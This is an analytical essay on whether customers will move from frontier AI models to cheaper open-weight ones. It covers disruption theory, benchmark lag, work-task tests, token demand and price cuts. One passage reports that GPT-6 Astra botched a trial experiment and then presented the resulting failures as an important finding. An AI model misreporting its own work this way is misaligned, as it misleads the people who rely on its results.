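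In four cases, a technology that had fallen behind its rival in performance later regained the lead. Gas-discharge lamps hardly improved for almost twenty years, during which arc-discharge lamps passed them. Gas-discharge lamps then improved enough to regain first place.

Sood and Tellis measured performance, prices and market shares, but not how much performance customers needed, so their results can't show whether overshoot helped any of the winners. Their definition of a technology also leaves out the contests that Christensen studied. Disk drives of every size would count as one technology because they all store data magnetically. Closed and open-weight language models would also count as a single technology. Sood and Tellis say their results do not cover new designs or business models.

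### What defenders of the theory reply

In 2016 MIT Sloan Management Review printed several responses to King and Baatartogtokh. In one of them, Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere, a business professor in Madrid, counts more than 40 earlier articles that test or challenge the theory of disruptive innovation, complains that 79 experts are too few for 77 industries, and says the theory has more than four elements (Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman, *Debating Disruptive Innovation*). His complaint about the number of experts is fair. But adding elements can only reduce the number of cases that have all of them, and it doesn't change how many cases show overshoot.

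Ezra Zuckerman of MIT suggested instead that overshoot is not central to the theory, and that the theory still helps explain why market leaders are vulnerable. This may be the best way to reconcile the theory with the survey, but the amended theory gives no reason to expect AI models to overshoot.

In 2014, the historian Jill Lepore attacked Christensen's case studies in *The New Yorker*. Michael Raynor replied in Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples*, accusing her of confusing the methods used to build the theory with those used to test it. Hand-picked cases are a reasonable way to develop an idea, but they can't show how often it holds.

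Christensen's later position is more modest. In *Disruptive Innovation*, Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018) write that improvement exceeds what customers can absorb in "many markets", and that the pace of disruption varies widely. Newcomers displaced leaders every few years in disk drives, but the process took decades in steel and discount retailing. Cheap hotel chains have rarely moved upmarket to challenge luxury ones, because nothing let them improve their service without raising their costs.

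Christensen and colleagues also defend the theory's record in forecasting. In 2004, Christensen and two co-authors published predictions for six industries, and four proved right. In another test, researchers used the theory to predict which of 48 new ventures inside the chip maker Intel would survive, without knowing the outcomes, and did better than chance. Business students also predicted the ventures' fates more accurately after a short lesson in the theory. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the study was small and that a venture's survival is a crude stand-in for market leadership.

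None of this shows that overshoot is common. The predictions about Intel depended on whether a venture was disruptive, whether Intel already led the market it was entering, and whether Intel had set up a separate unit to run the venture. The researchers could have got every prediction right without knowing whether any customer had more performance than they needed.

Established firms can also absorb a disruptive technology. *Do disruptive technologies really overturn market leadership* (2013), a post by the economist Joshua Gans on the blog Digitopoly, describes a study of almost six decades of speech recognition. New companies with disruptive technologies tended to compete with established firms at first and cooperate with them later, which lets the established firms keep their lead. Open-weight models may follow a similar path, since the big cloud companies already sell access to them alongside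 closed models.

### A starting estimate for AI

Someone who knew only that AI companies were improving their products quickly might use the survey's figures to put the chance that frontier models overshoot most customers' needs at between one in five and one in three. The estimate could be raised because AI buyers can choose a model for each task, and experts who were thinking about most customers would have missed overshoot that is confined to easy tasks. It could be lowered because customers usually found uses for the extra performance in the computing cases, which are the closest to AI.

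The chance that use moves to cheap models is higher than the chance of overshoot, because overshoot is only one possible cause. In at least 31 of the 77 cases, leaders lost ground without overshoot, and in Sood and Tellis's data a low starting price made disruption more likely. An office might move its email summaries to an open-weight model just to cut its bill, even though better summaries would help it.

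## How much of today's work cheaper models can do

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Stanford University and the inference host Together AI, tested small open-weight models on about a million requests. It reports that models small enough to run on a personal machine can handle 88.7% of the requests. Taken at face value, that would mean cheap models already meet most needs.

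### A million requests

About half of the requests were real messages people had sent to ChatGPT. Most of the others were reasoning questions in subjects such as mathematics, physics and chemistry, and about 38,500 came from two difficult multiple-choice exams. Every request was a single message with one answer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues left out chats longer than 32,000 characters. A 6,000-word contract has about 36,000 characters, so the building firm's request would probably have been too long.

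Saad-Falcon and colleagues counted a model as local if it uses at most 20 billion weights to calculate each token. Some much larger models qualify because they use only a few of their weights at a time. One is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion weights. The whole model still has to fit in memory, and the researchers ran it on a Mac with 128 gigabytes, several times what an ordinary laptop has.

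For the reasoning and exam questions, a model succeeded if its answer matched the correct one. Chat messages often have no single correct answer, so another AI model judged the local model's reply against one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba. The local model succeeded if the judge rated its reply better or called a tie.

| Year | Best local model | Memory of the machine | Requests handled |
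|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | 24 GB | 23.2% |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 48 GB | 48.7% |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 128 GB | 71.3% |

The share tripled in two years, but the machine's memory grew fivefold. Most of the improvement would have happened without the extra memory. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, which fits on a single gaming graphics card, averaged 66.7% on the same four sets of requests. Phones are much further behind. On an iPhone 16 Pro, which has 8 gigabytes of memory, a compressed model with 4 billion weights got 38% of a test sample right and took 37 seconds per request.

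### What the 88.7% counts

Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that local models handled 88.7% of the requests, counting a request as handled if any of more than 20 models handled it. No single model handled that many, so a user could match the figure only by knowing in advance which model would succeed on each request.

Choosing the best answer afterwards also counts lucky guesses as successes. One of the exams offers ten answers to each question. If 20 models guessed at random and independently, at least one would be right 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Real models often make the same mistakes, so the effect in the study must be smaller. Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge this effect and use it to explain why the local models together beat the best of three closed models on some of the tests.

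Comparing one model with another is fairer. Averaged over the four sets, gpt-oss-120b succeeded on 72% of requests, GPT-5 on 79% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 80%. Under the switching rule, a difference of 8 percentage points makes the closed model worth up to 8 cents more for every dollar at stake. In the contract example, the price difference is just under 3 cents, so the closed model is the better buy when more than about 35 cents is at stake. A cheap model that can handle 70% of requests may therefore get less than 70% of the business.

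Almost all of the gap comes from the reasoning and exam questions. On chat, gpt-oss-120b won or tied 89.2% of its comparisons with Qwen3-235B, compared with 89.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 88.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81.9% for GPT-5. The best closed models of 2025 may offer nothing extra that matters in an ordinary chat, or the judge may have been unable to tell a good reply from an excellent one.

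The chat test has other weaknesses. It compares local models with another open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, and counts a tie as a success even if both replies are poor. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also name GPT-4o as the judge in one passage and Qwen3-235B in another. If the judge was Qwen3-235B, it was rating its own replies. But the test may be too strict for some users, who would be satisfied with a reply slightly worse than Qwen's.

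The chats also date from 2024 or earlier, and people asked ChatGPT for things it could do then. Nearly half concerned arts, design, entertainment and media, and only 1.4% concerned office and administrative work. A company considering a cheap model would learn more by testing it on a few hundred of its own requests.

Success also depended on the type of request within a single field. In architecture and engineering, about 99% of the chats were handled by at least one local model, but only 41% of the reasoning questions were. The 41% may be too low. It comes from a breakdown in which local models together solved 63% of all the reasoning questions, which is less than the 88.3% in the main results and even less than the 67.3% that gpt-oss-20b solved alone.

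Saad-Falcon and colleagues also ran a small test of longer work, in which models use tools and take many steps. They used 165 general-assistant tasks and 80 command-line tasks, which a model carries out by typing commands. They ran the same open-weight models on the Mac and on a data-centre machine with eight Nvidia chips. MiniMax-M2.5, the best of them, completed 37.5% of the command-line tasks on the Mac and 39.7% in the data centre. It completed 14.2% of the assistant tasks on the Mac and 16.4% in the data centre.

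Running the models on the Mac therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, though it took about 11 times as long. The models failed most of the tasks on both machines, and the test included no closed models. The test doesn't support extending the 88.7% figure to longer work. Gpt-oss-120b, which handled 71.3% of the single messages, completed 28.2% of the command-line tasks on the Mac.

### Where the savings come from

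Intelligence per watt, the measure that gives the paper its title, is the share of requests a model gets right divided by the electrical power the chip uses. It rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025 for the best local model on the best local machine. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and a factor of 1.7 to better chips.

Data-centre chips are still more efficient than personal computers at running the same model. Nvidia's B200 chip achieved about 1.4 times the Mac's accuracy per watt when handling one request at a time. A data centre can also process many customers' requests together. When the B200 ran gpt-oss-120b on 64 requests at once, it produced about 30 times as many correct answers per unit of energy as the Mac did with one request.

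Saad-Falcon and colleagues also simulated a day with 80.2 million requests. Software called a router sent the easy requests to four small models on Macs and the hard ones to Qwen3-235B in a data centre. Compared with sending everything to Qwen3-235B, a perfect router would cut energy use by 80% and cost by 74%. A router that chose correctly 80% of the time would cut energy use by 64% and cost by 59%.

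The simulation assumes that every routing mistake sends the request to the large model, so answers never get worse. A real router would sometimes send a hard request to a small model and, like Zellinger and Thomson's cascades, would need a way to catch the wrong answer.

The savings come mainly from using smaller models, not from running them on a personal machine. Saad-Falcon and colleagues calculated the cost from prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where hosts sell access to models. A firm without a powerful computer could therefore save about as much by paying a host, so low cost is a good reason to leave a frontier API for a small model but a weak reason to run that model locally.

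### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight and closed models have both improved since the Stanford tests, so those success rates are out of date. The capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to reach a level a closed model has already reached, may stay useful for longer. Researchers estimate it with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and often combine many of them into one index.

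*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days before a model's weights were published a publicly available closed model had first scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out in December.

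The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. An average over all days is therefore longer than an average over release days.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 with the record of the best closed models. It found that the open-weight models lagged by an average of four months, up from three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

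That estimate depends on what counts as catching up. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as caught up with a closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is lenient, because a model that is probably still weaker can pass. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose to six months.

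The size of the gap also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend of one popular index from June 2026 and found that the gap would disappear on 3 December. Dborin warned against relying on this result because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months for the whole period. When 3 December came, Raschka measured the 93-day gap on a different index from the same company.

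Two measures of how far open models lag can differ by months, as they do for an older pair of models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with GPT-4o on Raschka's index when it came out in July 2024, 71 days after GPT-4o. Raschka's chart begins that same month, so the true lag may have been longer. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) used four other benchmarks, on which Llama scored 86 and GPT-4o 95.5. By that measure, no open-weight model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, more than seven months after GPT-4o's release.

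Developers can also prepare a model for a public benchmark by training it on very similar tasks. That is harder when the questions are secret. In a 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Part of this difference may come from the testing. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts, and a host can lower a model's score by setting it up badly.

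Models that run on personal machines are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that can run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was 6.3 months on a combined index and 12.4 months on LM Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

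Long answers further limit the size of the model a card can run, because the card has to hold the text of the exchange in memory as well as the model. Epoch AI assumed about 8,000 tokens of text, which leaves room for a model with roughly 40 billion compressed weights. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would leave room for only about 25 billion weights, based on Epoch AI's figures for memory use.

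| What was compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on its release day (Raschka) | 2 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| Best open-weight model, January to May 2026, lenient rule (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| The same, strict rule (Epoch AI) | 6 months |
| Average of 18 benchmarks, to June 2026 (Dborin) | just under 5 months |
| 17 benchmarks, public ones only | 4 to 6 months |
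| 17 benchmarks, private ones only | 8 to 10 months |
| Models for one gaming card, August 2025 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 12 months |

The lag also differs between skills. In hacking, for instance, it is 6 to 7 months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

These estimates all compare open-weight models with closed models that the public can use. Developers may have had equally strong closed models for months before releasing them. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. But the public models are the right comparison for predicting what customers will do, because customers can't choose a model that isn't on sale.

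Researchers also disagree about whether open-weight models are catching up. Cloutier and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, divide the history of language models into three eras and argue that the catch-up time has halved with each. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1, which began the era of reasoning models in September 2024, but only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the era of agents. Yet Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months to four.

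Both could be right, because Cloutier and colleagues time how long it takes to match the first model of an era, while the leaders keep releasing better ones. In the latest era, OpenAI and Anthropic together have released a model every 51 days on average, compared with every 120 days in the era before. At that pace, they had time for nearly three more releases before Kimi K2.6 matched Opus 4.5.

The effect of open-weight models' lag behind closed ones depends on whether customers' needs change. If a task needs only a fixed level of capability, an open-weight model should reach that level some months after a closed one does. For example, GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index when it came out in August 2025, and by April 2026 Kimi K2.6 had scored 151.6. Judging by these scores, customers satisfied with GPT-5 would have had an open-weight alternative within about eight months. But a customer who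 always needs the best model available would never switch, even if the lag were only a month.

### Test scores and paid work

A model can score higher than another on benchmarks and still be less useful at work. Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 in the tests by Cloutier and colleagues, who still preferred Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and largely to the limits of benchmarks, especially public ones that developers can train for.

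In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on its employees' work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders checked each result against a list of requirements for human employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely automate the task. The top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

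A score of 65% doesn't mean a model can do 65% of the job. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every one of those results if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a trial experiment on other AI models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. It would have taken someone who knew the subject to notice the mistake.

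The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to follow, but still produced a cluttered chart.

Newer models did no better at meeting the full standard. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met it on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they have nearly the same score on Epoch AI's capability index. If two closed models with similar index scores can differ by 17 points on work tasks, an open-weight model that is three months behind on an index could be much further behind on those tasks.

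On these tasks, frontier models clearly don't exceed what Epoch AI needs. A model that met more of the requirements would save its staff time on corrections, so paying for a better one makes sense. But this was a small test with a demanding standard at a single research organisation. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch AI would expect of a contractor, and some employers would need no more than that.

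The choice of tasks also makes failure more likely. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If testers drop tasks once a model can do them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. Charting may better indicate what work could move to cheap models. The standard for an acceptable chart is fairly stable, and once open-weight models can meet it, Epoch AI would have little reason to pay frontier prices for charting.

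The Remote Labor Index tests models on a broader range of work, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators decide whether a model's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 reached this standard on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. When the index first came out, the best score was 2.5%. Fable 5 succeeded nearly twice as often as Opus 4.8, so a customer with such projects would gain a lot from a better model.

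Some close observers think the best model is already more than people need for simpler work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, expects that Fable 5.2 won't be noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that the model is already not worth its price for many tasks. Their benchmark focuses on fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading.

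These are opinions, but they fit the Stanford results for chat. A customer who followed Mowshowitz's advice would still use a closed model from Anthropic, which makes both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5.

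## Whether needs level off or keep rising

A user satisfied with what a closed model can do today will probably have an open-weight alternative within a year, but by then may have found harder work for AI. How much use can leave the frontier APIs depends on how fast people's needs rise compared with how fast open-weight models catch up with closed ones.

### The case for a plateau

In *When will language models be good enough?*, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026) compares language models with airliners. When Boeing developed the 747 in the mid-1960s, aircraft had been getting faster and larger for years, and the company's main hope was a supersonic airliner. Sixty years later airliners still look much like the 747, because halving the time of an Atlantic crossing wasn't worth the extra cost and noise.

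Passengers would still have liked a shorter flight, so the limit was on what they would pay, as in Adner's model. Raffel expects something similar for AI because the cost of training a frontier model rises about fivefold a year, and at some point the improvement may not justify the cost. But supersonic flight stayed expensive, whereas the price of any given level of AI capability falls quickly. If the price of a supersonic seat had fallen to the ordinary fare within a year or two, most passengers would probably have bought one.

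Raffel also doubts that better models help with ordinary requests. Someone who wants a taco recipe gains nothing from a model that can settle open problems in mathematics. In another of Raffel's examples, the software developer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable to fix a small visual fault in an app. Fable built its own system for running the app and taking screenshots, and then changed two lines of code. Raffel thinks that a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better, and that the extra capability mainly lets people be lazy.

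However, someone has to choose and set up those tools for the weaker model, and it can be worth paying for a stronger one to avoid that work. A programmer who earns $60 an hour should be willing to pay up to $10 more for a model that saves ten minutes of preparation.

The technology writer M.G. Siegler made a similar case in *The AI Overkill Era* in June 2026, arguing that most people don't need the newest model for most tasks and that rising bills are making companies notice. Nvidia had just announced personal computers designed for local inference, and Apple had shown a version of its assistant Siri that answers easy requests on the device and sends harder ones to a data centre. Siegler expects most people to end up using a mixture of on-device and data-centre models. Siegler makes exceptions for coding and agents, but doubts the general public will use them heavily any time soon.

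Part of that argument became outdated within a few months, when OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices. Both essays also base their arguments on what people already ask for. People who needed AI only for recipes and short emails in 2023 could not have said what they would do with a model that works alone for a day.

### Longer tasks and the demand for tokens

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports, for example, that one early tester used the model to migrate 680,000 lines of code in less than a day, a job that would have taken a team of engineers weeks. Companies pick their best stories for a launch, so this result may not be typical, but a job like this is a new kind of demand, and small errors at each step would ruin it.

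Agents also use far more text than chatbots. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites data in which an average request contains about 6,000 tokens and a request from a coding agent contains about 25,000. It also cites reports that Apple lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, and that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month.

Epoch AI compared this demand with what the world's chips can supply. It calculated that if all of Nvidia's newest data-centre chips ran Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, they could produce about 20 billion output tokens a second for fairly short requests, but only 500 million when each request came with 128,000 tokens of text. If every programmer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, programmers alone would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

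Supply was growing about 3.4-fold a year, and the best available indicators of demand, such as the number of tokens Google processes, were growing about tenfold. More recently, Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Token use can grow rapidly without everyone needing a frontier model. Epoch AI expected the shortage to raise the price of tokens from large models, so that companies would keep those models for their most productive work and everyday users would move to smaller ones. Rising needs among programmers could therefore push other people towards cheap models.

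Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that tokens became much cheaper during 2026 while renting AI chips became more expensive. Phillips attributes the fall in token prices to cheap open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

### More tokens for the same money

In the nineteenth century the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient use of coal led Britain to burn more of it, because people found so many new uses for cheaper power. People in the AI industry invoke the Jevons effect for two different claims. One is that people use more tokens when the price falls, and the other is that they spend more on tokens in total.

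In September 2026 both claims looked right. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) cites a report by the trading firm Citadel Securities, which found that lower prices were increasing use and that overall spending on AI was still rising. Morgan Stanley expected Chinese competition to increase demand for computing power further by bringing in customers who could not afford AI before.

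By November the second claim was in doubt. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports OpenRouter's finding that spending on its marketplace rose 7.6-fold between the week of 5 January and the week of 16 November, while the average price per token fell by 83%. But in the latest four weeks, customers spent about the same as in the four weeks before, though they used 39% more tokens.

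Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises for each one per cent fall in price. If it is above 1, lower prices increase total spending, and at exactly 1, spending stays the same. OpenRouter's estimate fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. People were using many more tokens as the price fell, which does not fit Kedrosky's (2026) description, in *Chart of the Day*, of an elasticity approaching zero. At zero, a lower price would not increase use.

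The earlier estimate of 5.5 can't reflect price alone, because it would mean that halving the price multiplies use by 45. New models and new customers must have raised use at the same time. The later drop may therefore mean that fewer customers were arriving, which makes it weaker evidence of whether existing customers had all they needed.

Kedrosky points out that OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers and others who want the newest models, which makes the flat spending more surprising. However, the Chinese financial site 中财网 notes in *AI用量暴增支出却近乎停滞 效率悖论考验AI投资回报* (2026) that OpenRouter's figures leave out free models, subscriptions bought directly from model developers, and customers who bring their own accounts with a model developer.

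Data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending, also suggest that needs are leveling off. Its lead economist, Ara Kharazian, told Phillips that a fairly cheap model can now do a lot of work, and that the businesses using AI most were slowing their spending fastest. If heavy users discover new needs first, as one might expect, their spending should have slowed last.

AI use and spending are still growing quickly, however, even where growth has slowed. In *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, Tunguz (2026) reports that token use among Ramp's customers rose 11.1-fold and spending 4.7-fold, and that Anthropic's filing to go public shows sales up 13.6-fold. In *Patience on AI*, Patience (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose by 45% in the third quarter of 2026. That was down from 147% the quarter before, but at 45% a quarter, revenue would more than quadruple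 in a year.

Even a strong Jevons effect could leave need thresholds unchanged. The building firm might summarise each new contract at three cents a summary, but at a tenth of a cent it might summarise every contract in its archive and redo them whenever the law changes. It would then use many times as many tokens, but a model good enough for the first contract would be good enough for the rest.

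The OpenRouter figures allow a rough test of whether buyers have stopped moving to better models. If they had settled on one level of capability, the price they paid should have fallen as fast as the price of that level. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or about ninefold over the 45 weeks of OpenRouter's data. The price OpenRouter's customers paid per token fell about sixfold over those weeks. They seem to have taken most of the price decline as savings and used the rest to buy better models.

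In the latest four weeks, by contrast, the average price fell by about 28%, more than the 18% that a 13-fold yearly decline implies. Customers may have begun moving to weaker models, or the price war may have sped up. The comparison is crude because OpenRouter measures the price per token while Epoch AI measures the price per test answer, and some models use many more tokens per answer than others.

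### A model of growth and lag

A simple model shows how growth in demand and the capability lag together limit what open-weight models can serve. It assumes that:

- total demand grows at a steady rate g per month;
- all of the growth comes from tasks that frontier models have just made possible;
- demand for each task stays constant once the task exists;
- open-weight models can do each task L months after closed models can.

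Today's open-weight models can then do every task that existed L months ago. Those tasks made up all of the demand at that time, which was e^(−gL) times today's demand. The remainder needs a frontier model:

frontier-only share = 1 − e^(−gL)

If demand grows tenfold in a year, g is the natural logarithm of 10 divided by 12, or about 0.19 per month. With a lag L of four months, e^(−gL) is 0.46, so open-weight models can serve 46% of today's demand. The other 54% needs frontier models.

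| Growth in demand per year | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 8 months | Lag of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 54% | 78% | 90% |
| Twofold | 21% | 37% | 50% |
| 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, which usually need a data centre, are four months behind the frontier on average, and that models that run on one gaming card are up to twelve months behind. If demand grows tenfold a year, a firm's own gaming computer with a twelve-month lag could handle a tenth of today's demand, while an inference host with a four-month lag could handle nearly half.

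If needs level off, g is close to zero and so is the frontier-only share. This holds even if the lag is several years, because open-weight models eventually become able to do every task and no new frontier-only tasks appear. If needs grow rapidly, the frontier keeps a large share even if the lag shrinks. With tenfold growth, halving the lag from four months to two would reduce the share from 54% to 32%.

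These percentages are upper bounds, because in reality some of the growth is more of the old tasks. If a share s of the growth during the last L months went to tasks that became possible in those months, the result is:

frontier-only share = s × (1 − e^(−gL))

With tenfold growth, a four-month lag and a quarter of the growth going to new tasks, only 13% of demand requires frontier models. A low share of growth going to new tasks (s) is plausible because people take time to adopt anything new. A law firm may start using AI to check contracts two years after models became able to do it, and by then an open-weight model can do it too.

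The bound can fail if old tasks shrink. For example, if a company's agent begins to settle customer complaints from start to finish, nobody may ask for complaint summaries any more. If half the work that existed four months ago disappeared this way while total demand still grew at the tenfold rate, the frontier-only share would be 77% instead of 54%.

It can also fail if need thresholds rise for tasks people already do. A trading firm needs a better model once its rivals have one, even though the task has not changed. Such competition is probably common in finance, litigation and computer security, but rare in summarising contracts or answering routine email.

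The model also measures the work that only frontier AI can do. This differs from what frontier companies will sell, because some users who could switch to cheap or local models will stay with frontier services.

### New tasks or more of the old ones

Nobody seems to have measured s. Epoch AI says it doesn't know whether small or large models account for most of the growth in tokens, so its tenfold figure gives g but not s.

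Some of the growth comes from easy tasks. Google processes about 1.2 billion tokens a second, roughly a quarter of the world's total by estimates Epoch AI cites, and Epoch AI thinks many of its requests are for short summaries of search results. Dubach (2026) writes in *Jevons Paradox in AI* that Google processes 330 times as many tokens as two years ago, about 18-fold growth a year. A company that adds a summary to every search uses an enormous number of tokens but doesn't need a frontier model for each summary. Epoch AI also suggests that smaller, more efficient models may have made the fast growth in tokens possible.

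Near-daily use of AI has also more than doubled, according to Elliot Stewart in the October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Some of these frequent users may be trying tasks that only the latest models can do, but many are probably using AI for the kinds of writing and questions it could handle years ago.

Cheap models also make it worthwhile to repeat an old task on a huge scale. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* argues that much useful work, such as reading every scientific paper on a topic, only needs a good enough model applied many thousands of times. The supply of chips favours such work. Stewart cites an estimate by Jason Li, a researcher at Epoch AI, that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 30 and 170 million frontier agents at once, or almost 2 billion agents on a cheap model. A company that can split a job into simple pieces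 could therefore run at least eleven cheap agents on the chips needed for one frontier agent.

Coding is the best evidence that new tasks keep emerging. It uses many tokens, and models have only recently become able to finish large jobs without help. But each new ability stays exclusive to frontier models for a limited time. Raffel cites reports that open-weight models running on modest home computers are now nearly as useful as the closed coding agents of late 2025. The frontier keeps its lead in coding if programmers keep giving agents longer jobs, but loses it within months if they mostly give more agents the same jobs.

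Whether needs keep rising seems to depend on the company. According to 中财网's account of OpenRouter's study, when prices fall, large companies tend to keep the savings, while growing companies with products built around AI tend to use more of it. Frontier revenue also depends heavily on a few buyers. Patience reports that two customers supplied about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. A few companies with growing needs could therefore keep frontier sales rising even if most other customers had all the capability they wanted.

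If between a quarter and a half of the growth is in new tasks, then with tenfold growth and a four-month lag, 13% to 27% of tokens need a frontier model. That range is a guess, because the evidence about the share of growth in new tasks is indirect, but it implies that open-weight models can already do most of the work, measured in tokens. Frontier companies could still earn most of the money. If 20% of tokens need a frontier model and cost ten times as much as the rest, they account for 71% of spending.

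### Cheaper models from the frontier companies

Customers who don't need the best model can also buy a cheaper one from the company they already use. OpenAI sells its models in tiers, and in July 2026 it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest, by 80%. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that the cut came three weeks after the model's launch and that cheap Chinese open-weight models were putting pressure on OpenAI to justify its prices. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cut to greater efficiency and says GPT-5.6 helped make itself cheaper to run. Both explanations may be right, since competition gives a company a reason to pass on its savings from efficiency.

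A larger round followed on 22 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna for simple, high-volume work such as summaries and GPT-6 Sol for repeated professional work such as reviewing code. It kept GPT-6 Astra for the hardest jobs. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Sol cost half as much as its predecessor and Luna half or less, and that OpenAI described the new prices as permanent. Luna's price per million input tokens had fallen from $1 to 10 cents in under three months.

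Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same day, priced 20% lower per token than Opus 5. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports Anthropic's estimate that a typical job costs about 40% less, because the model also needs fewer tokens. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 matches Fable 5.1, its more expensive model from a few weeks earlier, on most work.

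The effect is easy to see in the building firm's contract summaries, each of which takes about 8,000 tokens of input and 400 of output. At the developers' own prices in September, 1,000 summaries would have cost:

| Model | Developer | Cost of 1,000 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | $1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | DeepSeek | $1.44 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | $2.88 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI | $12.96 |
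| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $20.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $40.00 |

Luna costs less than the models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.AI, three developers known for open-weight models. In early 2025 the firm could have saved about 90% by moving from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to DeepSeek v3. By September 2026 a customer who cared only about cost could save more by moving from Opus to Luna than to DeepSeek. The cost ranking can change with the task, because a model that reasons at length produces more billable tokens. Independent hosts may also charge less for an open-weight model than its developer does, which can change the ranking too.

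A cheaper model can be as good as the one a customer used before. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that Luna, when it spends longer on each answer, matches the older GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of factual accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Users who already got more than they needed from GPT-5.6 Sol can thus cut their bills without leaving OpenAI.

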